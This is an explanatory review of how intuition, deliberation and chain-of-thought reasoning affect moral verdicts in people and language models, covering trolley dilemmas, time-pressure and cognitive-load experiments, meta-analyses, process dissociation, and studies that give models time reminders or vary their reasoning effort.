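# Intuition, deliberation and step-by-step reasoning in the moral judgments of language models

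## What is being compared when a model is said to intuit or to deliberate?

A language model is a program that continues text, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and people ask them for moral advice. A model can answer a moral question straight away or write out some reasoning first. Researchers often call these the model's intuition and deliberation, terms from the psychology of human moral judgment.

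The words "intuit" and "deliberate" are borrowed from psychology, where Joshua Greene has claimed that people who deliberate give more utilitarian verdicts. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2026) asks whether the same is true of language models. In this literature, a utilitarian verdict endorses harming one person to save several, while a deontological verdict rejects the harm, in line with a rule against harming people. These labels describe only the answers, so a person or a program can give a utilitarian verdict without any commitment to utilitarianism.

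### The switch case and the footbridge case

Most of the experiments use sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several others. Two are used often. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and pulling a lever would divert it onto a side track, where it would kill one person. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five people is to push a large man off a bridge onto the track, where his body would stop the trolley but he would die.

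People judge the switch and footbridge cases differently, although both involve sacrificing one person to save five. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected answers from 70,000 visitors to a website. Averaged over countries, 81% endorsed the sacrifice in the switch case and 51% in the footbridge case, and people in every country supported pulling the lever more than pushing. These percentages are less reliable than their order, because visitors chose to take part and roughly a third of them were young, college-educated men. Older studies found less support for pushing, and Greene, in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, described a consensus against it.

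The cases differ in two ways. The death on the side track is a side effect of saving the five, whereas the man on the bridge dies as a means of saving them, and he has to be pushed. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson devised a third case, the loop, that helps to separate these differences. The side track curves back to the main line, so the trolley would still reach the five if the one person's body did not stop it. That person is arguably a means too, but nobody pushes anyone, and Awad and colleagues found 72% in favour. This suggests that the pushing is a large part of why people judge the first two cases differently.

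### Greene's theory and Haidt's

The idea that quick and slow thinking differ in kind is much older than the research on trolleys. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast decision-making in AI, traces it through several decades of psychology and notes that it remains controversial. Greene's dual-process theory applies the idea to moral judgment. In this theory, the thought of hurting someone "up close and personal" triggers an automatic emotional response that favours the deontological verdict, while controlled, effortful reasoning, which can weigh harms against benefits, favours the utilitarian one. Pulling a lever triggers little or no such response, so most people count lives and pull it. Anyone who endorses the push has to override the emotional response first.

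Overriding an emotional response takes time, so Greene expected people who approved of harms like the push in the footbridge case to answer more slowly than people who rejected them. He expected no such gap for impersonal dilemmas like the switch case, and he reports both results. *An fMRI investigation of emotional engagement in moral judgment* (2001), his group's first brain-scanning study of these dilemmas, found that dilemmas like the footbridge case produced relatively more activity in areas that neuroscientists link to emotion, and dilemmas like the switch case in areas they link to reasoning and control.

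The theory also allows for conflict between responses. In Greene's crying baby case, villagers are hiding from soldiers who will kill everyone they find, and a baby's crying will give them all away unless its parent smothers it. The baby dies either way. People take a long time to decide and disagree about the answer. Slow cases like this one produced more activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region that becomes active when responses compete, than cases where people quickly rejected the proposed action. However, inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region is risky, and later experiments that hurried or distracted people have given the theory mixed support.

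*On the Wrong Track*, a critique of Greene, distinguishes the claim that automatic processing generates deontological judgments from the claim that controlled processing generates utilitarian ones. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other. If every moral judgment were automatic, for instance, the claim about deontological judgments would still be true. Both claims are about what causes a judgment, so Greene could still be right even if a person thought for a long time before refusing to push the man in the footbridge dilemma, provided the thinking did not contribute to the refusal.

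In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt (2001) proposes the social intuitionist model, in which reasoning normally does nothing to produce a moral verdict. The verdict appears in consciousness suddenly, with a feeling of approval or disapproval and no awareness of any steps that led to it. Reasoning comes afterwards, typically because someone wants a justification, and the person then argues like a lawyer defending a client. Arguments can change minds, though mostly other people's, by triggering new intuitions.

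Haidt allows two ways for private thought to change a moral judgment. People sometimes override an intuition through logic alone, mainly when the intuition is weak and they have attention to spare. Or, while thinking about a situation, they imagine themselves in another person's place and have a competing intuition. He expects both to be rare, though perhaps less so among philosophers.

Haidt and Greene agree that fast intuition drives much of moral judgment, but they disagree about what more thinking would do. If Haidt is right, further thought should mostly leave a verdict unchanged, whether it is utilitarian or deontological, and supply better arguments for it. On Greene's account, further thought should make verdicts more utilitarian.

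### How a language model reaches an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one token, such as the verdict "Yes", usually by a weighted random draw. It adds that token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

A standard language model runs once for each token it writes, and each run passes the text through the same fixed sequence of layers, whether the question is hard or easy. Each token the model writes becomes input to all later runs, so the model can build on intermediate results it has written down. Text in which a model works through a question before answering is called a chain of thought. Writing one lets the model perform more steps of computation in sequence than a single run allows.

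For a yes-or-no dilemma the difference is easy to write down. Let *x* be the question and *a* the verdict. A direct answer, which the experimenter takes before the model has written any reasoning, follows the probability *p*(*a* | *x*). If the model writes a chain *c* first, the probability of the verdict is an average over all the chains it might have written, weighted by how likely each one was:

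*p*(*a* after reasoning | *x*) = Σ *p*(*c* | *x*) · *p*(*a* | *x*, *c*), summed over every chain *c*

A model can give an answer one probability when it responds at once and another when it reasons first. In an invented example based on the footbridge case, a model that has to answer at once gives "Yes, push" a probability of 0.2. When it reasons first, it compares the number of deaths in 70% of its chains, and 90% of those end in Yes. In the other 30%, it focuses on using a man as an object, and 10% of those end in Yes. The overall probability of Yes is now 0.63 + 0.03, or 0.66. Much of the increase from 0.2 depends on which line of thought the model tends to start on.

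### Ways of getting a model to reason, or not to

Experimenters have several ways of switching reasoning on and off, and they do not all change the same thing.

The simplest way to keep a model from reasoning in writing is to demand a direct answer. Himmelreich reuses a prompt from an earlier study that mentions the trolley problem, asks "Should I pull the lever?" and tells the model to answer only with Yes or No and to give the number of people who will die. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without special training in reasoning, gives the verdict before the death count when it complies, so the count cannot be a written step towards the verdict. The count might still play some part inside the model's layers. A direct answer therefore rules out written reasoning but leaves open what the model computed before answering.

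An experimenter can also ask the same model to think step by step before it answers, which is called a prompted chain of thought. The model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, stay the same, but the extra words in the prompt could shift the verdict by themselves. Haidt had a similar worry about interviews with people, that an interviewer who challenges every answer may produce "an unnaturally reasoned form of moral judgment" and then mistake it for the ordinary kind.

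Reasoning-trained models, such as OpenAI's o3, write a chain of thought before answering without being asked. Their developers have trained them to do this, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. The same "Yes or No" prompt therefore affects o3 differently from GPT-4o, because it limits only o3's final answer and not the reasoning before it, which is often hidden from the user. The two models also differ in date and training, and any of these differences might affect their answers on whether to push a man off a bridge.

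Some models have a thinking mode, a setting that makes them reason before answering without changing their weights. Comparing a model's answers with the setting on and off is the cleanest of the four comparisons. But training in reasoning may already have changed how the model answers with the setting off, so its direct answers may not resemble those of a model that never had such training.

### The analogy and what it predicts

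The clearest statement of the analogy uses language models to explain people, rather than the reverse. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) try to explain human norms by modelling a human mind as a language model that completes patterns. An immediate response or a short chain of thought represents intuition, and a long chain represents deliberation.

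Leibo and colleagues use a familiar puzzle as their example. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The likely immediate continuation is "10 cents", which is wrong. A chain that includes the two equations leads to 5 cents. Leibo and colleagues interpret cognitive load, a second task such as rehearsing digits during a judgment, as a rival process that keeps interrupting the chain, leaving only what experience has already built into the network. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is to prevent the chain altogether and take a direct answer. Telling the model to hurry is a more doubtful substitute, because it does not reduce the computation behind each token.

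Conflict also has a counterpart in language models. If a question makes incompatible continuations likely, the probabilities for the next step are spread out, which is called high entropy. An even split between Yes and No has an entropy of one bit, and a 99-to-1 split has about 0.08 bits. Leibo and colleagues suggest that people experience such a spread as a sense of conflict, and that deliberation is a learned habit for resolving it. In their account, the same network produces both the quick response and the long chain of reasoning, with no separate system for slow thought.

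This fits moral dilemmas less well than it fits the bat-and-ball puzzle, because the puzzle has a right answer for a long chain of reasoning to find, while the footbridge case has no agreed answer. Practice also blurs the line between intuition and deliberation. On their account, reasoning that someone repeats often enough becomes part of the network and happens automatically. A model whose training text includes decades of argument about trolley problems might therefore give the considered answer from the first token, in which case its direct answer would be a poor stand-in for a gut reaction.

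The difference between short and long chains also does not determine which verdict the long ones will favour, so that prediction has to come from Greene's theory. Together, they imply that a model should endorse the push in the footbridge case more often after a chain of thought than in a direct answer. The switch case should show little change, because there is no strong aversion to override and the direct answer should already favour the lever. Signs of conflict, such as a more even split between Yes and No, should be greater in the footbridge case. If longer chains correspond to slower human answers, chains that end in approval of the push should also be longer than those that end in refusal.

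Either of Greene's two claims can be false without the other being false, in models as in people. If a model endorses the push when it answers directly, that is evidence against the claim that utilitarian verdicts need deliberation. If a model first answers Yes and then changes to No after reasoning, that is evidence against the claim that deontological verdicts come from automatic processing, at least if the reasoning caused the change.

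Haidt's model implies instead that direct and reasoned verdicts will mostly agree, and that the chain will justify the direct verdict. Leibo and colleagues are closer to Haidt than to Greene here. They hold that norms already built into the network change through repetition and hardly at all through argument, and that a chain can grow more biased as it gets longer. They give the example of a partisan who works out the correct ratios from a table of gun-control data, dislikes the result, and keeps reasoning until finding an excuse to discard it. A model with a strong enough aversion to the push might likewise reason at length and return to its initial answer of No.

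## How much do cognitive load, time pressure and reflection shift human verdicts?

If utilitarian verdicts depend on controlled reasoning, as Greene claims, distracted or hurried people should endorse fewer sacrifices, and people who stop to think should endorse more. Across dozens of experiments, verdicts shift in the direction he predicts by only a few percentage points on average, and one of the largest experiments found no overall effect.

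### Distraction and hurry

In an early test, Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2008), in *Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, gave 82 students dilemmas like the footbridge case, in which the sacrifice involves direct violence and people disagree about the answer. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, report that each dilemma appeared on a screen one character at a time above a scrolling stream of digits, and that participants under cognitive load also had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. Load slowed utilitarian verdicts by about 0.75 seconds but did not slow deontological ones. It did not change how many sacrifices people endorsed.

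Greene and colleagues took the delay under cognitive load as direct evidence that utilitarian verdicts use controlled reasoning. A change in the verdicts would have been stronger evidence. Load may slow the reasoning without stopping it, in which case people with enough time will finish it and give the same answer.

Limiting the time should prevent that. Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and moral judgment*, gave 67 psychology students ten dilemmas. One group had at most eight seconds to answer each question, and the other had to wait three minutes before answering. In the three dilemmas where someone uses violence against a person as a means of saving others, the hurried students gave the deontological answer 52% of the time, compared with 31% for those who had to wait. The other seven dilemmas showed no reliable difference. A second experiment set no time limit but told 80 students either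 to answer quickly and intuitively or to deliberate. The result was similar, at 50% against 32%.

These are large effects, but they rest on three dilemmas, and the eight seconds began only after the students had spent about 27 seconds reading the story, long enough to start weighing lives. Suter and Hertwig distracted another group for three minutes and then asked for intuitive answers. This group gave the deontological answer 31% of the time, the same as the students who had deliberated for three minutes. Perhaps people need time to overcome a first reaction but do not have to spend it reasoning consciously.

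A much larger experiment did not find the same pattern. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016) tested time pressure on 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Half had to answer within 35 seconds, and the rest had to wait at least that long. A separate experiment tested load on 311 Swedish students. Both experiments used the switch, footbridge, fumes and lifeboat cases. In the fumes case, hitting a switch diverts poisonous gas from a room with three patients to a room with one. In the lifeboat case, throwing an injured person overboard keeps the boat afloat.

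| Share endorsing the sacrifice | Time pressure | Forced delay | Load | No load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 66% | 59% | 67% | 72% |
| Footbridge | 25% | 15% | 9% | 11% |
| Fumes | 59% | 55% | 69% | 80% |
| Lifeboat, victim will die anyway | 46% | 51% | 73% | 70% |
| Lifeboat, victim might live | not tested | not tested | 23% | 18% |
| Average | 48.6% | 45.3% | 46.0% | 50.7% |

Neither average difference was statistically significant. Time pressure raised willingness to push the man off the footbridge by ten percentage points, the opposite of what Greene's theory predicts. Cognitive load lowered approval in the fumes case by eleven points, as the theory predicts, but had no clear effect in the other cases.

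The manipulations may have been too weak. A limit of thirty-five seconds to read a paragraph and answer a question puts little pressure on people. Tinghög and colleagues checked that time pressure made people more intuitive on a different task, but with a limit of seven seconds. In the load experiment, some students only watched a tiring video before the dilemmas and had nothing to remember while answering. Still, a weak manipulation would explain a missing effect better than a ten-point effect in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

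Other differences in the same data were larger than the average effect of either manipulation. Men endorsed 53% of the sacrifices and women 44%. The wording of the lifeboat case mattered far more. Among students without load, 70% approved of throwing the injured person overboard when that person was going to die anyway, and 18% of a second group approved when that detail was removed.

### Prompted reflection and second answers

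Experimenters can also try to make people think more. In samples of 92 and 72 people, Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) tested whether moral verdicts changed when people first took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers that includes the bat-and-ball problem. Tinghög and colleagues summarise the result as a shift towards utilitarian verdicts. But the puzzles also teach people that their first answer is wrong and that some arithmetic will fix it. People who apply that lesson to the footbridge case may count lives because they have just been doing sums.

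Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports on a study of another kind of reflection. Thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms but did not change their sensitivity to consequences. A model writing a chain of thought is doing something closer to this than to solving puzzles, so this result is a reason not to assume that more reasoning must favour the sacrifice.

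All these experiments compare groups or conditions, so they cannot show what a particular person would have answered at first. In *The intuitive greater good* (2019), Bago and De Neys used a two-response method to find out. Participants first answered a dilemma against a deadline and under cognitive load, then considered it again with no time limit and gave a final answer.

Quinlan and Cohen report that 87.5% of final utilitarian verdicts had been utilitarian from the start. If people reached these verdicts by correcting an intuition, most of them should have started with a deontological answer. Of all pairs of first and final answers, about 74% were utilitarian both times, 11% went from deontological to utilitarian, and 10% were deontological both times, leaving roughly 5% that went from utilitarian to deontological.

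People in the two-response study might have repeated their first answer merely to look consistent. Bago and De Neys could check this against a separate group that gave only one answer, without a hurried one first. That group gave utilitarian answers 85.4% of the time, compared with 84.5% for final answers in the two-response study. If a wish to be consistent had strongly affected the final answers, the difference should have been larger.

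The few changes of mind do fit Greene's theory. About half of the people who began with a deontological answer switched, compared with about one in sixteen of those who began with a utilitarian one. Reflection therefore favoured the sacrifice, but the overall rate of utilitarian verdicts rose only from about 79% to 85% because few people began with a deontological answer. Most people approve of the sacrifice in these dilemmas. Few approve of pushing the man off the footbridge, so first answers to that dilemma might well be different.

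### What the experiments show when pooled

*The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) is a meta-analysis that averages the results of 68 studies with 14,003 participants. Ego depletion means tiring people out beforehand, for instance by keeping them awake, and induction means prompting them to think more or less, through instructions or puzzles. The meta-analysis measures effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. A positive value means that more reasoning went with more utilitarian verdicts.

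The average was *g* = 0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.12, just short of statistical significance. Where verdicts are evenly split, 0.06 corresponds to a shift of about three percentage points. The average was 0.03, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.13, in studies that used only dilemmas involving direct violence, which Greene had argued are the only fair test.

Even 0.06 may be too high. Surprisingly few small published studies contradicted Greene's theory, which suggests that some went unpublished. A standard correction that fills in the apparently missing studies lowered the estimate to −0.02. A second correction gave −0.11, although Rehren warns that it tends to overcorrect. But studies that had confirmed that their manipulation worked averaged 0.11, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.21, so the effect may be real but hard to produce. However, studies that combined several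 manipulations, which should have had the best chance of producing it, averaged −0.09.

A later meta-analysis, *Intuitive deontology?* (2025), used about twice as many studies and found more support for a link between intuition and deontological verdicts. Its co-author rmrahal (2025) reports 731 effects from 139 studies and an odds ratio of 1.18 (interval 1.10 to 1.26), so the odds of a deontological verdict were 18% higher when people judged intuitively than when they deliberated. If half of people reject a sacrifice after deliberating, about 54% would reject it intuitively.

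The two meta-analyses disagree less than their conclusions suggest. An odds ratio of 1.18 converts to about 0.09 on the scale Rehren used, well inside Rehren's interval. Both results are compatible with a shift of three or four percentage points. They differ on whether the evidence rules out a shift of zero, and missing studies would be a problem for both.

### Process dissociation

A sacrificial dilemma offers two answers, so a person who gives more utilitarian answers must give fewer deontological ones. Someone might endorse a sacrifice because they care more about saving lives or because they mind causing harm less, and the verdict would be the same. Conway and Gawronski (2013) separated these two motives with a method called process dissociation.

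The method needs two kinds of case. In an incongruent case, a rule against harming and a count of the consequences support different answers. In the footbridge case, for example, pushing the man breaks the rule, but it kills one person and saves five. In a congruent case, both support the same answer because the harm would do more damage than it prevents, as it would if pushing the man only stopped the trolley from denting a parked car.

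The method assumes that with probability *U* a person decides by the consequences, rejecting the harm in the congruent case and accepting it in the incongruent one. Otherwise, with probability *D*, the person follows the rule and rejects the harm in both. If neither applies, the person accepts the harm in both. This gives two equations:

*P*(reject, congruent) = *U* + (1 − *U*) · *D*

*P*(reject, incongruent) = (1 − *U*) · *D*

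Subtracting the second from the first leaves *U*, and dividing the second by (1 − *U*) gives *D*:

*U* = *P*(reject, congruent) − *P*(reject, incongruent)

*D* = *P*(reject, incongruent) / (1 − *U*)

If people reject the harm in 90% of congruent cases and 50% of incongruent ones, then *U* = 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40, and *D* = 0.50 / 0.60 = 0.83.

Now suppose that load raises rejection in the incongruent cases from 50% to 58%. People might attend less to consequences, with *U* falling to 0.30 and *D* staying at 0.83, in which case rejection in the congruent cases would fall slightly, to 88%. Or the rule might influence them more, with *U* staying at 0.40 and *D* rising to 0.97, in which case rejection in the congruent cases would rise to 98%. Researchers could not tell these explanations apart by testing only incongruent cases.

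Conway and Gawronski had 56 students judge both kinds of case, some of them while remembering a string of characters. Load left *D* unchanged and lowered *U*; *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* also describes the drop in *U*. Greene's theory predicts this pattern, which is more specific than a change in the overall rate of approval. The pattern has not held up especially well. Rehren pooled 12 studies that used the method, with 2,577 participants, and found an average effect on *U* of 0.11, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.23.

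Quinlan and Cohen object that the method assumes anyone who decides by the consequences always gives the matching answer, so it counts every mistake as a lack of concern for consequences. In the worked example, if load made a quarter of people answer at random, rejection would fall to 80% in the congruent cases and stay at 50% in the incongruent ones. *U* would drop from 0.40 to 0.30 although nobody's moral outlook had changed. Random answers would also lower *D*, to 0.71, so the finding that *D* stayed the same is some evidence against this explanation, though 56 people are too few to rule it out.

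Load might also make people more reluctant to act in general. In most of these dilemmas the utilitarian answer is to act, so this reluctance looks like a loss of concern for consequences. Gawronski and colleagues (2017) added a third parameter to measure general reluctance to act, and in two studies of 194 people each they traced the effect of load to that parameter. If they are right, the effect of load is little evidence about how people weigh lives against rules.

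Trémolière and Bonnefon, whose work Quinlan and Cohen also discuss, varied the number of lives at stake. Cognitive load reduced approval of killing one person to save five, but not of killing one to save 500. The number of lives made a difference only to people under load, who should have been least able to take it into account. This seems to count against the interpretation that the larger number makes the utilitarian answer easy enough to reach under load.

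### Does a utilitarian verdict express concern for everyone?

Kahane and colleagues (2015) also objected that people can endorse a sacrifice without impartial concern for the greater good. Utilitarianism requires giving everyone's welfare equal weight, including that of distant strangers. Someone who approves of pushing the man off the footbridge may just be less troubled by violence.

Bostyn lists several studies in which people with more empathic concern gave more deontological verdicts, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.30. Bostyn attributes this link to an aversion to the harmful action and says it has little to do with sympathy for the victim. *Priming intuition disfavors instrumental harm but not impartial beneficence* (Capraro, Everett and Earp, 2019) separated approval of harming people as a means from concern for everyone's welfare. Encouraging people to rely on intuition lowered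 their approval of such harm but did not change their concern for everyone's welfare. So where intuition reduces utilitarian verdicts, it may affect only what people think about causing harm.

Conway, Greene and two colleagues (2018) replied with process dissociation. A person with little aversion to harm has a low *D* and so gives utilitarian verdicts even if their *U* is no higher than anyone else's. Antisocial people can therefore look utilitarian on the usual measure, but people with a high *U* do care about the greater good. Conway and colleagues thus answer the claim that sacrificial verdicts never express such concern, but they also concede that a count of verdicts alone cannot show whether they do. Most of the experiments on load and time pressure report only that count.

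Behaviour also offers some support for the reply. Bostyn and two colleagues (2018) told participants in a laboratory that five mice were about to receive a painful but harmless shock, unless they pressed a button to divert it to a single mouse. When people only read about the situation, 34% chose not to divert the shock, compared with 16% when the mice were in front of them. Bostyn and colleagues interpreted this as genuine concern for the greater good. But the participants' earlier answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what they did, which is a reason for caution about any hypothetical verdict.

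Rehren is persuaded by Kahane's objection that sacrificial dilemmas measure utilitarian thinking badly. Defenders of Greene's dual-process theory could use this objection to explain away the weak results, but Rehren points out that they would also lose most of the evidence for the theory, which comes from the same dilemmas.

### How large an effect would match people?

On the more favourable estimate, a model that resembled people would endorse sacrifices slightly more often after reasoning than when answering directly. The difference would be about four percentage points where approval is near 50%, and smaller where approval is low. In the footbridge case, for instance, the same odds ratio would raise approval from 13% to 15%.

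Detecting a four-point difference reliably takes about 2,400 independent answers in each condition. An experimenter can easily collect that many from a model by asking the same question repeatedly, but the result would apply only to that question. In Tinghög and colleagues' experiment, time pressure raised approval by ten points in the footbridge case and lowered it by five in the lifeboat case. Rehren likewise found that effects varied mostly within studies and very little between them. A fair comparison of models with people therefore needs many dilemmas. A ten-point shift on one dilemma, in either direction, would not be unusual in people.

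If reasoning raised a model's approval by 30 points in every dilemma, its effect would be much larger and more regular than that of human deliberation. People do change their verdicts that much when the content of what they consider changes, as the lifeboat wording shows. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, showed 130 people arguments by ChatGPT against their own verdicts, and 32% reversed themselves in the switch case and 37% in the footbridge case. The study had no group that simply judged twice, so some might have changed their minds anyway, but only about 16% did in Bago and De Neys's studies, where people reconsidered without hearing a new argument. A large shift in a model may likewise come from the particular arguments in its chain of thought. Congruent cases would help to show whether those arguments make the model give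 more weight to the number of lives or less to the harm.

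## Can an instruction to hurry or to reflect stand in for time pressure?

If an experimenter adds "You have 4 seconds to answer" to the footbridge case and accepts only a one-word reply, a person has less time to think. But a language model with 80 layers runs the question through all 80 before it gives a verdict, with or without the warning. The warning adds about ten tokens to the input, which slightly increases the total arithmetic but not the number of sequential steps.

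Written reasoning raises that number, because a chain of *n* tokens before the verdict allows up to (*n* + 1) × 80 steps in sequence. A chain of 200 tokens allows up to 16,080. Forbidding the chain brings the figure back to 80, and this restriction is the closest thing a model has to a time limit. A deadline in seconds would mostly test how fast the software runs. *ABHBench* (2026) tests models on the moral choices in a video game. Human players face a countdown on about 70% of those choices, but the benchmark pauses the countdown for models because most current ones cannot reply within the few seconds allowed.

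If a model is free to write, an instruction to hurry might reduce its computation by shortening its chain of thought. If the experimenter accepts only a single token, any effect must come from the instruction's meaning or wording. The model may be imitating hurried people, whose answers appear in its training data, perhaps along with psychologists' reports about them. Or the extra sentence may shift the probabilities for reasons unrelated to hurrying. This second possibility is serious. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) cites work by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly unambiguous scenarios.

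People can follow an instruction to hurry or to reflect by actually thinking less or more. Suter and Hertwig got about the same result when they asked students to answer intuitively as when they limited the students' time. What people think about matters too. In one of the experiments Kara-Yakoubian describes, thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms, but thinking about their intuitions did not.

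A model can also answer like someone who has thought harder, even if it has done no more computation. In *Resource-rational moral judgment*, Wu, Ren and colleagues asked people how acceptable it would be for a doctor with ten patients in a queue to treat the first in line first. The most serious case was always further back. When all the patients were sicker, approval of following the queue fell from 5.6 to 4.0 on a seven-point scale, and approval of treating someone else first rose from 4.2 to 5.4. Wu and colleagues attribute this to people making the effort to weigh outcomes when more depends on the answer.

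Ratings from a June 2023 version of GPT-4 moved in the same directions, from 7.0 to 6.5 and from 3.4 to 4.8. But the model gave each rating as a single number, so it could not reason at greater length when the stakes were high. When Wu and colleagues asked it whom the doctor should treat first, it always followed the queue. Two other models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral 8x7B, showed no reliable change in this scenario.

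### Rules whose text and purpose conflict

The most detailed test of time instructions uses rules instead of trolley problems. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) asked people and models whether someone had broken a rule. One rule bans shoes in an apartment to keep the floor clean. A visitor in brand-new shoes violates the rule's text but not its purpose, while a barefoot visitor with filthy feet violates its purpose but not its text.

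People consider both a rule's text and its purpose when judging whether it was broken, but the balance depends on how long they have. In a 2023 experiment by Flanagan and colleagues, one group had to answer within 4 seconds and another had to wait 15 seconds before answering. In the hurried group, the share of people who said the rule was broken rose by about 48 percentage points when its text was violated and by about 39 when its purpose was violated. In the group that waited, the figures were 66 and 24. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that people first react to whether the behaviour was morally bad, and that a delay lets them suppress this reaction and go by the rule's text.

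As in Greene's theory, a slower response overrides a quick moral one, but here the slower response favours the letter of a rule, whereas in Greene's theory it favours breaking one. Judging whether someone broke a rule also differs from judging whether he acted wrongly. A person can think that a blind man with a guide dog broke a restaurant's ban on dogs and also that he did nothing wrong. None of these cases involves sacrificing one person for others, so they cannot show whether deliberation makes verdicts more utilitarian. They can show whether an instruction about time affects a model as real time pressure affects people. They are well suited to this because the human effect is much larger than the three or four points typical of sacrificial dilemmas.

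In the human comparison, people in the group that waited also had to justify their answers in a short paragraph, so time was not the only difference between the groups. Nunes and colleagues left this requirement out when they tested models, because it might have prompted a chain of thought.

Nunes and colleagues first checked that models could apply rules. They compared 115 people with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2 90B, using published cases and new ones written after the models' training data ended. A rule's text and its purpose both influenced every model on both sets. Unexpectedly, people and all four models gave slightly less weight to the text in the new cases, which is hard to explain if the models had only memorised published answers. Nunes and colleagues then repeated the test on four newer models with varied prompts. The median correlation between the models' average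 answers and people's was 0.91.

### Four seconds or fifteen

Study 2A used the first four models. After each case, the prompt included either "Remember: you will only have 4 seconds to answer" or "Remember: you must reflect 15 seconds before answering". The models replied with a single token, so they did the same amount of reasoning in both conditions.

The reminders had no detectable effect on GPT-4o or Llama 3.2. They affected Gemini Pro 1.5 and Claude 3 Opus, but only partly in the way that time affects people.

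| Share of answers that the rule was broken | "4 seconds" | "15 seconds" | Effect of a delay on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro 1.5, only the text violated | 54% | 70% | rises |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, only the purpose violated | 46% | 49% | falls |
| Claude 3 Opus, only the text violated | 89% | 98% | rises |
| Claude 3 Opus, only the purpose violated | 18% | 24% | falls |

Both models matched people when only the text was violated. When only the purpose was violated, Gemini's change was small and not statistically significant, while Claude's was significant but in the opposite direction to people's. A model that had memorised the human result should have matched people in both kinds of case.

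Study 2B collected about 10,000 answers each from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3. It also varied the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the question) and the numbers assigned to "Yes" and "No". This time the reminders affected all four models. After the instruction to reflect, Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash gave more weight to the text and less to the purpose, as people do, while GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 gave more weight to the purpose.

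These effects were inconsistent when Nunes and colleagues divided each model's answers into six overlapping subsets, four by system prompt and two by numbering. Text and purpose influenced every model in every subset, but the reminder changed the weight Haiku 4.5 gave to the text in only four subsets and had a detectable effect on Qwen 3 in only two. Any effect is harder to detect in a smaller subset, but one that appears only under some system prompts looks more like sensitivity to wording than a change in how the model judges.

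Nunes and colleagues argue that a model that has mastered the concept of a rule should ignore the reminders, because it is not short of time. On this view, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 did better than the models that behaved more like people, and a close match with people is a reason to suspect memorisation. A match could also come from role-play, because some of the system prompts told the model that it was a participant in a psychological study. A model that plays this role well should answer as a hurried participant would, even if it has never seen the published results and understands rules perfectly. The experiment cannot distinguish role-play from memorisation, but a match produced by either would not mean that the model had thought less.

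Nunes and colleagues also report that the human pattern was clearest in models with fewer parameters, but the evidence is thin. The two groups of models differ in age as well as size, and Qwen 3 does not fit. It failed to follow the human pattern, and although it has 235 billion parameters, more than Llama 3.2's 90 billion, it uses only 22 billion of them for any one token. Nunes and colleagues themselves call for comparisons between models of different sizes from the same family.

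The design also cannot show whether a difference came from the instruction to hurry, the instruction to reflect, or both, because every prompt included one of them. Because of a coding mistake, models judged four cases per run with the four-second reminder and eight with the reminder to reflect, the reverse of the original experiment. Nunes and colleagues doubt that this mattered. In Study 2B, some system prompts also left the format of the reply open. If a model sometimes wrote a few sentences before its verdict when asked to reflect, part of the effect might come from the extra computation.

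### Changing the amount of reasoning

Study 3 removed the reminders and instead varied the models' reasoning effort. Nunes and colleagues tested five models that let users set this effort to low, medium or high: GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-OSS 120B. Each model completed 60 runs of eight cases at each level.

Effort had no detectable effect on GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash. With about 480 answers per effort level, the study could probably have detected a change as large as the one in humans, where the influence of the text grew by 18 points, but it could easily have missed a change of three or four points.

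Claude Sonnet 5 gave less weight to the text as effort increased, whereas a delay leads people to give it more. A violation of the text raised the model's share of "broken" verdicts by 79 percentage points at low effort, 76 at medium and 69 at high.

At low reasoning effort, GPT-OSS 120B judged more readily that a rule had been broken than it did at medium or high effort. The differences were 0.48 and 0.38 in the statistical model's units, and they depended on whether the person had violated the rule's text, its purpose or both. Nunes and colleagues describe the results for both models as a trend towards purpose. The GPT-OSS result is less reliable because they discarded ten of its 60 high-effort runs for invalid answers.

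Nunes and colleagues conclude that models mostly apply rules fluently, without needing to work through them. They add that people may be similar. If a delay only gives people the chance to suppress a first reaction, waiting longer than 15 seconds should change little. That is plausible, but models in the study still reasoned at the lowest setting, which was low effort. The human experiment compared almost no time with some time, so the corresponding test for a model would compare a direct answer with a reasoned one. A model reasoning at low effort may already have made any correction it was going to make.

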